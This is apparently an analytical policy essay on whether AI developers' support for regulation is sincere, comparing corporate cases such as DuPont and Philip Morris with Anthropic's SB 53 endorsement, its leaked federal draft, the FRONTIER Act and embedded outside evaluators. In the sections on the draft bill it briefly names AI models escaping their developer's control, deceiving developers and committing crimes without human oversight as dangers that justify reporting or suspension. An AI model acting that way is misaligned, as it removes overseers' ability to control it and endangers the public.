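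The timing of DuPont's decisions fits a scientific explanation as well as a commercial one. The 1986 change followed the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole and an internal study that concluded continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. In March 1988, DuPont announced its phase-out less than a week after a scientific panel reported that ozone was already disappearing over the northern hemisphere. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe thought this proved little, because the company had already settled on substitutes in 1986 and knew that the panel's findings would bring stricter rules anyway.

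The debate over HCFCs comes closest to the fifth step. These substitutes damaged the ozone layer less than CFCs did, and DuPont hoped to use them to meet as much as 40% of future demand. When environmental groups proposed limits on HCFCs, DuPont objected. Its support for protecting the ozone layer had weakened when protection threatened its new business. DuPont's public-interest argument was that customers without HCFCs would keep using CFCs for longer. That argument would be harder to dismiss if DuPont had earned nothing from HCFCs. By 1991, DuPont had accepted limits on the most damaging HCFCs.

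DuPont's gains were also smaller than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall profits on the remaining CFCs and restricted HCFCs, and electronics manufacturers switched to cleaning methods that needed no CFC-like chemical. Someone who judged DuPont's motives by its eventual profits would underestimate how attractive the treaty looked in 1986.

### Comparing the rule with what would otherwise happen

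Whether a company gains or loses from a rule can depend on what would happen without it. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion with no new law, $90 billion under a mild law and $60 billion under a strict one. If the alternative to the mild law is no law, supporting the mild law costs the company $10 billion. If the alternative is the strict law, the company gains $30 billion by supporting the mild one. If either alternative is possible, the company gains from the mild law when the chance of the strict one is above 25%, because at 25% the company's expected value without the mild law is also $90 billion. Observers who agree on all these values can therefore disagree about whether the company made a sacrifice, because they disagree about what would have happened without the mild law.

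Companies can also forestall a strict law by restraining themselves, without asking for a mild one. After a leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the American chemical industry's trade association made every member join a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care. Lyon described heading off government intervention as one of the programme's main aims. He contrasted it with DuPont's phase-out, saying that an industry acting together is usually protecting itself from regulation, while a company acting alone may be trying to bring regulation about.

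Lyon had tested the first idea with John Maxwell (not the Maxwell who studied DuPont) and Steven Hackett in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). They used membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely each American state was to regulate, and found that companies cut toxic releases more where regulation was more likely. Bad publicity alone might explain the cuts, since a federal law had required companies to publish their toxic releases from 1987. However, Bui found that disclosure alone had not caused the reductions at petroleum refineries. Innes and Sam (2008) studied a voluntary federal programme for cutting toxic releases and also found evidence that companies wanted to forestall regulation, as well as to avoid boycotts and stricter enforcement. They found no sign that companies were trying to attract environmentally minded customers.

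Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett thought the public was unlikely to lose from this. If the industry did too little, citizens could still campaign for a law, using the money and effort they had saved by not campaigning earlier. That depends on citizens noticing when the industry has done too little.

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) found in experiments that modest voluntary programmes made voters, environmental activists and government officials less keen on strict regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

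In one example from Malhotra (2019), participants said how strongly they supported measures such as a ban on plastic food packaging. They then learned that companies had promised to use either 30% or 70% recycled plastic, and that either half the industry or all of it had joined. The researchers used the answers to simulate political contests. Supporters of regulation won 68% of them when there was no voluntary programme. This fell to 4% when the whole industry adopted the 70% standard, and to 16% even when it adopted only the 30% standard. Participants paid more attention to how many companies had joined than to what the companies had promised.

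These experiments concerned environmental programmes and measured support in surveys, not votes in a legislature. They still suggest caution about the safety policies that most large AI developers now publish, because a shared voluntary standard may reduce demand for a law even if the standard is weak. A company that wants a law can address this concern by asking legislators to make the standard binding, as Anthropic did in California.

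### Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53

Anthropic (2025) was the first large AI developer to endorse SB 53, on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature's final vote. The exact text it endorsed is easy to identify. The outcome was still open, since Governor Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 the year before.

Anthropic already did much of what the bill required. It published a policy for managing catastrophic risks and issued system cards with its models, and it wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". But the bill would also place new legal obligations on developers. They would have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, give it confidential summaries of risk assessments for models they used internally, and protect whistleblowers, and they would face fines for breaking their own published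 commitments. For Anthropic, the largest loss was probably the freedom to weaken or abandon its practices later. The value of that freedom depends on what Anthropic intended to do, which outsiders can't observe.

The law probably had little effect on rivals as well. As signed, SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and its computing threshold excludes most start-ups. Anthropic named Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft as having adopted similar practices, so they too could comply without much change. It did not mention Meta or xAI. Any advantage the law gave Anthropic was over large developers that disclosed less than it did.

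Anthropic could also gain from a rule that stopped its rivals from disclosing less in future. It argued that, without a law, competition might tempt developers to cut back on safety and disclosure. A company could want to prevent this for the public's sake, because it has spent money on safety and doesn't want cheaper competitors, or for both reasons.

Choosing the baseline is harder. SB 53 cost Anthropic a little money and limited its freedom somewhat compared with no law, but it was a much lighter burden than a revived SB 1047 would have been. Anthropic said it preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" in that bill from the previous year. The veto of SB 1047 made a strict Californian law unlikely in the short term. But New York's legislature had already passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act than the one Governor Hochul later signed, so a milder Californian law could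 serve as a model for weakening it. On the evidence available in September 2025, a self-serving company might have preferred SB 53 to waiting, although no public document shows that Anthropic reasoned this way.

The endorsement was also politically risky. Two months earlier, Congress had considered barring state AI laws for ten years, and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan had proposed steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome rules. Anthropic was publicly helping a Democratic state do what the administration opposed, while hoping to sell its models to federal agencies. It tried to limit the offence by saying it would prefer a federal law. The stance may also have pleased some customers and recruits, which would offset part of the risk.

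Legislators never offered Anthropic a version of SB 53 that removed the company's advantage. Anthropic did ask for more than the bill contained, including greater detail about developers' tests and a power for regulators to update the rules. But it already published long reports on its tests, so providing that detail would have cost it less than most developers. A better test of Anthropic's sincerity would be whether it supported a duty that it didn't yet perform and that would cost it at least as much as its rivals. Together, the low compliance cost and the real but uncertain political risk make the endorsement modest evidence of sincerity.

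### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture through fear-mongering and of damaging start-ups by encouraging state laws. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has made a more general version of the argument. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, but argues that their warnings create a demand for rules, which established developers are well placed to shape because they know far more about the technology than legislators do.

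Developers have a strong reason to seek protection from competition because they face so much of it. R Street reports that five or six companies have taken turns in the lead, with about ten more close behind, and that the price of a given quality of AI has fallen by roughly 80% since 2023.

An exemption for small companies doesn't fully answer this argument. A successful start-up will eventually cross the threshold and face rules that legislators modelled on its largest competitors' documents. Legislators can also lower the threshold or add duties once a law exists. Anthropic itself warned that the computing threshold might miss some powerful models and asked for rules that regulators could update. Each additional state law also makes a large legal department more valuable. On this view, the system of regulation that SB 53 begins matters more than the law's current compliance costs.

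Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had supported the exemption for smaller developers and that start-ups were among its most important customers. The exemption is the better answer, because a company trying to keep newcomers out would want the law to cover them while they were small and short of money. A developer with $500 million in revenue can afford to publish a safety policy. The point about customers is weaker, because the start-ups that buy Anthropic's models mostly aren't trying to build competing ones.

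Kennard's model also counts against the idea that SB 53 raised rivals' costs. In her model, a rule helps the company with the advantage by raising its rival's cost per unit, which makes the rival produce less. Writing a safety policy costs about the same however many customers a developer has. A fixed cost like that gives a large competitor little reason to raise its prices or sell less. It can keep small companies out of a market, but SB 53 exempts them.

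The suspicion that Anthropic wanted a mild law to forestall a stricter one is harder to answer than the suspicion that it wanted to burden newcomers, and it is closer to what most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared. A company that wanted to forestall strict rules would defend the existing duties as sufficient and resist new ones that applied mainly to itself, whereas one that wanted to burden newcomers would push to lower the revenue threshold.

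## Test one: does the firm accept enforcement by others?

A company gives up little by promising to behave well if it alone decides whether it has kept the promise, and more if someone else can inspect it, fine it or stop it from selling a product. Its position on a bill's enforcement clauses is therefore better evidence of sincerity than its position on the bill's aims.

Like the fines for breaking a safety plan discussed earlier, enforcement costs a pretender more than an honest company. But even an honest developer may reasonably fear a regulator that makes mistakes or bears grudges. Suppose a developer earns $50 billion a year from one model. A 45-day suspension would cost it about $6.2 billion in sales. A careful developer with a 1% chance of suspension would expect to lose $62 million, while a careless one with a 20% chance would expect to lose $1.2 billion.

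Suppose a court must approve any suspension, and the chance of one falls to 0.2% for the careful developer and 5% for the careless one. The careful developer saves about $49 million and the careless one about $925 million. Both prefer court approval, so asking for it does not prove bad faith, but the careless developer would give up much more to get it.

### What to look for in the text

This test begins with who picks, licenses and pays the evaluators. An evaluator that depends on a developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee for this contract is fixed. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In an experiment with 473 factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random to about half of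 them, paid those auditors from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and their factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the assignment, the payment or the rechecking mattered most.

The next question is who can block a model and what they must prove. An agency that can suspend a model first and defend the decision later can act within hours, while one that must first persuade a judge is slower. The length of the delay depends on the standard of proof and on whether the judge must give weight to the agency's technical opinion.

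Penalties should be compared with what a company could gain by breaking the rule. A fine of $1 million a day comes to $365 million a year, or 0.7% of revenue for a developer that brings in $50 billion. If the developer would gain more than $365 million a year by breaking the rule, it may treat the fine as a cost of doing business.

A regulator's power to update the rules matters more in AI than in slower-moving industries, because a test that is demanding today may be trivial in two years. The state laws a bill would displace also matter, because a federal bill that adds one duty and removes three state ones may leave a company with less to do.

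### Philip Morris and the FDA

Philip Morris, the maker of Marlboro, passed a simple version of this test. In the 1990s it joined other tobacco companies in fighting an attempt by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to regulate cigarettes, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that existing law gave the agency no such power. By then Philip Morris had begun calling on Congress to grant that power, and it kept supporting the idea until Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009.

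The company's motives are unusually well documented because legal settlements forced tobacco companies to publish millions of internal papers. McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched those papers for *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* and found that the company supported regulation as part of a campaign to repair its public image, which was hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale. Philip Morris hoped regulation would make it look like a legitimate, responsible business and improve its position in lawsuits.

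In the earlier model's terms, Philip Morris valued being believed so highly that it could accept large losses from regulation without caring about public health. It also stood to gain from the law itself. Philip Morris sold about half of America's cigarettes, and restricting advertising and requiring the FDA to review new products would make it harder for smaller brands to catch up. Competitors that opposed the bill called it the "Marlboro Protection Act".

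The Act still gave the FDA real power to set standards for tobacco products and keep new ones off the market. But it barred the agency from banning cigarettes altogether or requiring companies to remove all the nicotine, the two decisions that would have threatened Philip Morris most. In 2015 the company joined R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard, which had both opposed the Act, in suing the FDA over guidance on changes to labels and packages. The suit adds only a little to what the internal papers had already shown, because a company can accept a regulator and still dispute one of its decisions.

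Philip Morris's case shows that a company's acceptance of a regulator doesn't prove the company is sincere. It also suggests checking whether the regulator has power over the company's most profitable product, because a self-serving company has little to lose by accepting a regulator without that power.

### Four carmakers and California

In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California's air regulator to cut the average greenhouse-gas emissions of their new cars by 3.7% a year for model years 2022 to 2026, a nominal cut of about 17% over five years. The Trump administration was then proposing to freeze the federal standard at its 2020 level and to end California's power to set its own.

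Unlike Philip Morris, the four carmakers accepted a burden that their competitors escaped. General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler sided with the administration in court that October. If the administration had won, those companies could have sold cheaper or more powerful cars under the looser federal rule while the four still honoured their agreement.

The agreement also brought political trouble. By September the Justice Department was investigating whether the four companies had broken antitrust law by acting together. It closed the inquiry in February 2020 without taking action. The companies probably did not foresee the inquiry, in which case it isn't evidence of what burdens they were willing to accept when they made the agreement. Better evidence is that they stayed in the agreement after the inquiry began and, in August 2020, signed binding contracts with California, as did Volvo.

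The carmakers also had commercial reasons. They wanted to design one set of cars for the whole country, and California's standards applied in more than a dozen other states. The agreement also partly protected them from the Obama administration's stricter standard, which required cuts of nearly 5% a year and which they might have faced if California had won in court. Nobody has published internal papers from the carmakers like those from Philip Morris, so we can't say how much each motive mattered. Judging by the public record, the carmakers' agreement is still better evidence of sincerity than Philip Morris's campaign. The carmakers took on a cost that their rivals avoided, and after the commitment had become more expensive, they made it harder to escape.

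### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

Two federal texts from 2026 have enforcement clauses that can be compared closely: the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, and a draft bill that Anthropic privately gave to congressional offices.

Politico obtained the draft and reported on it on 16 October. An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed it and said it represented proposals the company had been advocating since June, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The 37-page text then spread online. Rijo's *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (2026) notes that it does not mention Anthropic and that every page is marked confidential and "Last edited 9/29/26". The draft was unfinished, with an empty findings section and blanks or brackets in place of the penalties.

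The table compares the text of the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) with published accounts of Anthropic's draft.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power that makes a model "frontier" | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁵ operations |
| Who approves evaluators? | The Commerce Department licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
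| Who hires them? | The developer | The developer |
| How often do they report? | At least every six months | Every 180 days |
| Who can suspend a model? | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| How long is the first suspension? | Up to 45 days | 45 days |
| How much harm must be at stake? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | The same |
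| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Can the regulator tighten standards? | Yes, for safety plans and evaluators | No |
| State safety laws displaced | Disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting | The same, plus state orders suspending a model |

Several rows are nearly identical, including some that critics attacked. The biggest differences concern the evaluators and the powers to suspend a model and to update the rules.

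#### Evaluators

Under the FRONTIER Act, an organisation that wants to evaluate the largest developers must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its methods. With that plan, it must convince a new Under Secretary of Commerce that models which pass will be acceptably safe. The evaluator sends each report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot review a draft of the final report and ask for changes before the government sees it. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the evaluator has seven more to say whether the fixes are adequate.

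The strongest incentive is the threat to the evaluator's licence. The Under Secretary must revoke it if a model the evaluator approved turns out not to be acceptably safe, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This gives evaluators a reason to be strict even though developers choose them. But the bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, so losing the licence would be their main punishment.

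Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, pointed out that Anthropic's draft has no licensing or standards for evaluators. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft forbids a developer from making payment depend on the result, but the developer can still hire someone else next time. The Gujarat experiment supports Bullock's concern. It also counts against the FRONTIER Act, which also lets developers choose their evaluators and relies on licensing to limit the damage.

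#### Suspending a model

If an evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, both texts give the evaluator 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, but they differ greatly in what happens next.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the model on a preliminary judgement, without warning if the danger was too urgent to wait. The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, the Secretary would have 30 days to decide, and the government would have to justify its order. This first order would expire after at most 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. Courts could not intervene before the final order, except on constitutional claims. After that, a court in Washington could overturn it only on narrow grounds, such as that it was arbitrary or unlawful.

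Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to take its case to a federal court before anything was suspended. Hashim reported that the department would have to make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's findings, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to either. The court would also have to consider how a suspension would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

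Going to court first is not unusual in American safety law. When workplace inspectors find an imminent danger, the Labor Department asks a federal court to order it removed. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, made this comparison. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the Labor Department can get a temporary order without notifying the employer, and that mistakes with advanced AI may be irreversible. He also argued that the evaluator, which the developer would pick, might be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

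Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied a suspension could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, and a person who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years. Breaking the Act's ordinary duties could cost up to $1 million a day for each violation. Anthropic's draft left its penalty amounts undecided, so they can't yet be compared with the Act's.

#### The harm thresholds

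Much of the criticism concerned the draft's requirement that a model put more than 50 people at risk of death or serious injury, or threaten more than $1 billion in damage. 陈 (2026) observed in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a report on the Chinese site ifeng, that no publicly disclosed AI accident had done that much harm. But the legal question is how much harm a model might do in the future. The FRONTIER Act uses the same numbers, and Cimino said Anthropic had taken them from California law. The numbers are therefore poor evidence that Anthropic wanted weaker enforcement than the sponsors of the rival bill did.

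Anthropic's draft lists fewer dangers that can justify a suspension than the FRONTIER Act does. The draft covers biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control. The Act also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and some crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, including extortion and theft. All of these dangers must still threaten harm on the same scale.

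The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report any loss of control of a frontier model, even if nobody was hurt. Anthropic based its draft on the June policy framework, which requires a report of a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Under the framework, a developer would not have to report a model that escaped but did no physical harm, although it would have to report some cases of a model deceiving its developer. Regulators would therefore not learn of many near misses that could warn them of a worse accident.

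#### Updating the rules and displacing state laws

The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for developers' safety plans within 180 days and to review them every year. Officials could therefore make the duties stricter without a new Act of Congress. But the Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, not lower them. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to act before the law covered those models.

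Anthropic's draft would not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Together with preemption, this would leave Congress as the main route to stricter rules in the areas the law covered. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year earlier, it had asked California for rules that regulators could update, so the draft was weaker on this point than the company's public position.

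Both texts would displace the same three kinds of state safety law, while leaving states free to protect children. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules, so states would keep some power to enforce where they could not legislate. Anthropic's draft would limit states further by preventing their legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thought this would probably make a court order against a dangerous model harder to get than under existing law.

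Critics also complained that the draft stopped other federal officials from suspending a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, which makes the Secretary's emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the draft, however, the Act gives that power to someone who can use it immediately.

### Where Anthropic's draft was stronger

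The draft's threshold for computing power is ten times lower than the FRONTIER Act's, so it would cover models that a developer had trained more efficiently. Hashim called the draft weak overall but said it had better provisions on developers' security, models that escape containment and the risks of using AI to automate AI research. 陈 reported that the draft would also protect whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act has no such protection, although it would let the public report incidents confidentially.

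Anthropic's draft might also require outside evaluation of more companies. The FRONTIER Act requires licensed evaluators only for developers that have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Smaller frontier developers with at least $1 billion in AI spending need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety plans. Anthropic's draft uses a revenue test of $500 million. Extending the duty to smaller companies is not a sacrifice for Anthropic, though, since it would have to hire evaluators under either text and its smaller competitors would now have to hire them too.

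Anthropic was willing to accept many duties, including some that the rival bill lacked, so it is hard to describe the draft as an attempt to avoid regulation altogether. But Anthropic was less willing to let a government department decide on its own whether the company had met those duties.

Anthropic had publicly taken the same position two years earlier, when it was much smaller and had less revenue to protect. In July 2024 it asked California's legislators to remove a proposed new agency from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. Legislators largely made these changes, and Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. This history makes it less likely that the 2026 draft reflected a sudden commercial calculation, but a long-standing dislike of official discretion can also be self-serving.

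### Anthropic's reply

Cimino said the draft translated Anthropic's published framework into legislative language because federal policymakers had asked what it would look like as a bill. He said the company had shared the draft with a few offices and that it did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He argued that a power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but agreed that the burden of proof must not be so high that nobody could use the power.

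Anthropic also promised changes. Cimino called the preemption wording "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). He said the new version would make clear that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut down a model. He was also open to revisiting the harm thresholds.

The promised changes matter because Anthropic had said in June that it opposed any federal preemption unless the federal law was at least as strong as its own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic could say that the draft met this condition because the draft was based on the framework. But a company that chooses its own proposal as the minimum can keep such a promise by proposing little. Cimino stated a stricter condition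 in October, saying Congress should override state safety laws only with "a very strong federal standard". Mowshowitz thought the draft fell well short of that.

Cimino's other defence was that some members of Congress will not vote for a safety bill unless it restrains regulation somewhere. The history of the FRONTIER Act supports him. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would back an AI bill preempting state laws, until Trahan agreed. A federal law may not be able to pass without preemption. That would explain why the draft contained some preemption, but not why it offered so little federal enforcement in return when a bill with more enforcement was already before the House.

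The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 7 December that his team had written the text after requests from congressional offices, had gone beyond what it was supposed to do, and had made mistakes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. He said he had not read it. If so, the draft is weaker evidence of his own intentions, which are probably closer to the legislative principles he published in November. It is still evidence of what Anthropic's policy staff considered worth asking for, and legislators mostly deal with the staff.

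### What the draft reveals about Anthropic's motives

A confidential draft can be better evidence than a public endorsement. Anthropic did not publish its draft, so the wish to look responsible to the public explains less of what it contains. Philip Morris's internal papers were valuable for the same reason. But the draft was also an opening proposal in a negotiation, and Anthropic may have asked for what seemed achievable instead of what it wanted, so we cannot infer from it the strictest rule the company would accept.

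The baseline matters here too. The draft would have cost Anthropic money and exposed its models to suspension, compared with having no federal or state laws. But the FRONTIER Act is the fairer baseline, because it had been before the House for two months by September 2026, and Anthropic's draft would have spared the company that bill's licensed evaluators and a Secretary who could act first. Hashim feared that passing Anthropic's version would use up the political opportunity for a stronger law.

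Anthropic has an honest reason to distrust officials as well as a commercial one. Hashim described it as the target of a capricious executive branch. Mowshowitz, who criticised the draft severely, wrote that the government already had a crude power to take models down. He said it had used that power on Anthropic's Fable 5 and damaged relations with American allies as a result. He took the risk of abuse seriously, but thought the answer was a formal power to suspend models, with developers able to challenge a suspension quickly in court. The FRONTIER Act comes close to that, except that it delays the court challenge until after the final order.

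On the evidence so far, Anthropic accepts inspection and a limited risk of being stopped, but it has not accepted a regulator with much discretion. That is moderate evidence against the strongest claims about its willingness to be regulated. It is far too weak to show that Anthropic's support for regulation is self-serving, because a sincere company with Anthropic's recent experience might also want a judge involved. The revised draft will be a better test. If the rules were clear, a licensing system for evaluators would do little to expose Anthropic to political abuse, so fear of the government would be a poor explanation for leaving it out of the second draft.

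### Illinois and Massachusetts

Illinois's SB 315, now law, gives outsiders more power than earlier state laws do. IAPP's *A view from DC* identified yearly independent audits as its main distinguishing feature, whereas California's SB 53 mostly relies on developers to describe their own conduct. Supporting the Illinois law is therefore better evidence that a developer accepts enforcement than supporting California's, though a developer that already pays for outside reviews gives up less by supporting SB 315.

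A developer's support for Illinois's SB 315 counts for less if the developer also supports a federal law that would replace it with something weaker. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would replace the Illinois audit. The FRONTIER Act would replace it with a yearly federal audit and add licensed evaluators for the largest companies, while Anthropic's draft would replace it with more frequent evaluations by people who had certified themselves.

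Massachusetts's S. 2630 requires much less, since a developer could comply by disclosing that it used no outside evaluators. A company that already works with evaluators would give up almost nothing by endorsing the bill, and it might gain if the disclosure embarrassed a competitor. A developer could make its support more informative by asking legislators to require outside evaluation and set rules on who may serve as an evaluator.

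### OpenAI's blueprint

Testifying to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would license the most capable AI models and could take the licence away from a company that broke the safety rules. OpenAI's blueprint for federal legislation, published in June 2026, proposed a less powerful body, a federal evaluator for advanced models that could not block their release.

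The blueprint would also put pressure on developers through third-party audits, transparency reports that outsiders could compare, and a condition on government purchasing under which a developer might lose public contracts. The Institute for Security and Technology's critique, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), found that these requirements depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. It described the blueprint, which reads like a list of duties, as a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. Until those methods exist, a developer could support the duties without having to meet them.

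As legislation has become more likely, OpenAI has asked for a weaker regulator. It can defend an evaluator with no power to block models by arguing that developers might be more open with scientists who cannot punish them, and that the government may not yet know enough to decide which models are safe. But the same arguments were available in 2023, when the science of testing was less advanced and OpenAI wanted an agency with more power. The shift fits the reputational motive described earlier, though a company that had changed its mind about licensing would behave the same way.

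Anthropic's draft goes further than OpenAI's blueprint on the narrow question of who can stop a release, and the FRONTIER Act goes further than either. Comparing the two companies on this evidence is slightly unfair to Anthropic, because only OpenAI's document was written for the public. OpenAI might ask for stronger or weaker rules in private than it does in public.

### Evaluators inside the companies

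Anthropic and OpenAI have both let outside evaluators work inside the company without waiting for a federal law. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

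| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Four organisations |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can remove confidential information |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto reports | Evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the evaluator more freedom to look for problems the company did not expect. An evaluator with an agreed scope can examine only what the agreement covers, which may not include the most embarrassing problem. OpenAI's arrangement involves more organisations, so one that became too friendly with OpenAI would have less influence over what the public learns. Anthropic also works with other evaluators, but gives them less access and more limited rights to publish.

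OpenAI could use its right to request a delay to protect the public, for example by asking for two weeks to fix a security hole. But a delay until after a model's release would deprive customers and regulators of the report when they most need it. The number of delays OpenAI requests, and how its evaluators respond, will be more informative than the wording of the agreement.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. But bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot dismiss them. No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep its evaluators, and METR cannot fine either company or order it to withdraw a model. These agreements are closer to the installment costs that Quek described, which a company incurs for as long as it chooses. If the company ends the arrangement early, or an evaluator reports that it has obstructed the work, the main penalty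 is bad publicity.

The agreements are still useful evidence because they let outsiders see information a company might prefer to keep private, which is riskier for a company with more to hide. A company could strengthen the evidence by backing a law, such as the FRONTIER Act, that would require it to accept such an arrangement and require the evaluator to report to the government.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

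The European Union's code of practice for AI offers a rare chance to compare all six companies on the same document. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. In July 2025 the Commission published the code, which is voluntary and explains how to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter calls for independent outside evaluation of the most powerful models, with some exceptions.

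Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign and said the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. Signing exposed a company to little extra enforcement, because the Act binds developers whether or not they sign, and the Commission promised signatories a simpler way to show compliance. A signature is therefore weak evidence of sincerity. Meta's refusal is somewhat more informative, since it gave up the simpler route to avoid the code's terms.

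In *Governing AI* (2023), Microsoft proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models and require companies to run them in licensed data centres. This would have exposed Microsoft to real enforcement, but it might also have brought it customers, because it owns many of the world's largest data centres. Rivals that rented computing power from smaller providers would have had more trouble complying. A proposal without the data-centre licence would have been a better sign of sincerity.

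Google was less enthusiastic about a new regulator, telling the Commerce Department in June 2023 that it preferred existing agencies, with technical guidance from a central body, to a "Department of AI". A year later it opposed SB 1047. These positions are consistent, and Google had not first gained a reputation for wanting a powerful AI regulator. It has offered less evidence of support for outside enforcement than Anthropic has, but its response to a real bill matched its general statements more closely.

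The same is true of Meta, which also opposed SB 1047. A company that openly resists enforcement fails this test, but it isn't being insincere. Its opposition may even help legislators, because they know what to expect when they ask for its advice.

xAI's record points both ways. Its founder, Elon Musk, said in August 2024 that California should probably pass SB 1047, although the bill would have applied to xAI and most large developers opposed it. xAI was then behind its main competitors, so a law that slowed the leaders might have helped it. In December 2025 xAI sued to block another California law, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it would expose trade secrets and violate free speech. Musk's endorsement cost xAI nothing once the governor had vetoed SB 1047. The training-data law had passed and was about to take effect, and xAI went to court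 to avoid obeying it.

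## Test two: does the firm accept liability for harm?

Regulators try to prevent harm, while liability is a company's legal duty to pay for harm it has caused, which courts can enforce. Its expected cost is the chance of harm multiplied by the damages. If an accident would cause $20 billion in damage, the expected cost is $20 million for a careful developer with a 0.1% chance of causing it and $1 billion for a careless one with a 5% chance.

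Accepting liability costs a company more if it expects to cause harm, whereas an audit fee is about the same for everyone. Suppose being trusted is worth $100 million to each developer. A careful developer that expects to pay less than that in damages would accept liability to earn the trust, while a careless one that expects to pay more would not.

Legislators also need to know less to impose liability than to write detailed rules, because the developer chooses the precautions and pays if it chooses badly. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that liability can reduce risk cheaply without discouraging innovation, especially when uncertainty is high.

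### A company cannot pay more than it owns

If a developer has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, its expected liability is $10 billion. But a developer worth only $10 billion would go bankrupt after paying that much of the $1 trillion, so its expected loss is $100 million. The victims bear the rest unless the government helps them.

This limit can make a careless developer as willing to accept liability as a careful one.

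| Developer | Chance of $1 trillion in damage | Expected cost if it could pay in full | Expected cost if it is worth $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.1% | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Careless | 5% | $50 billion | $500 million |

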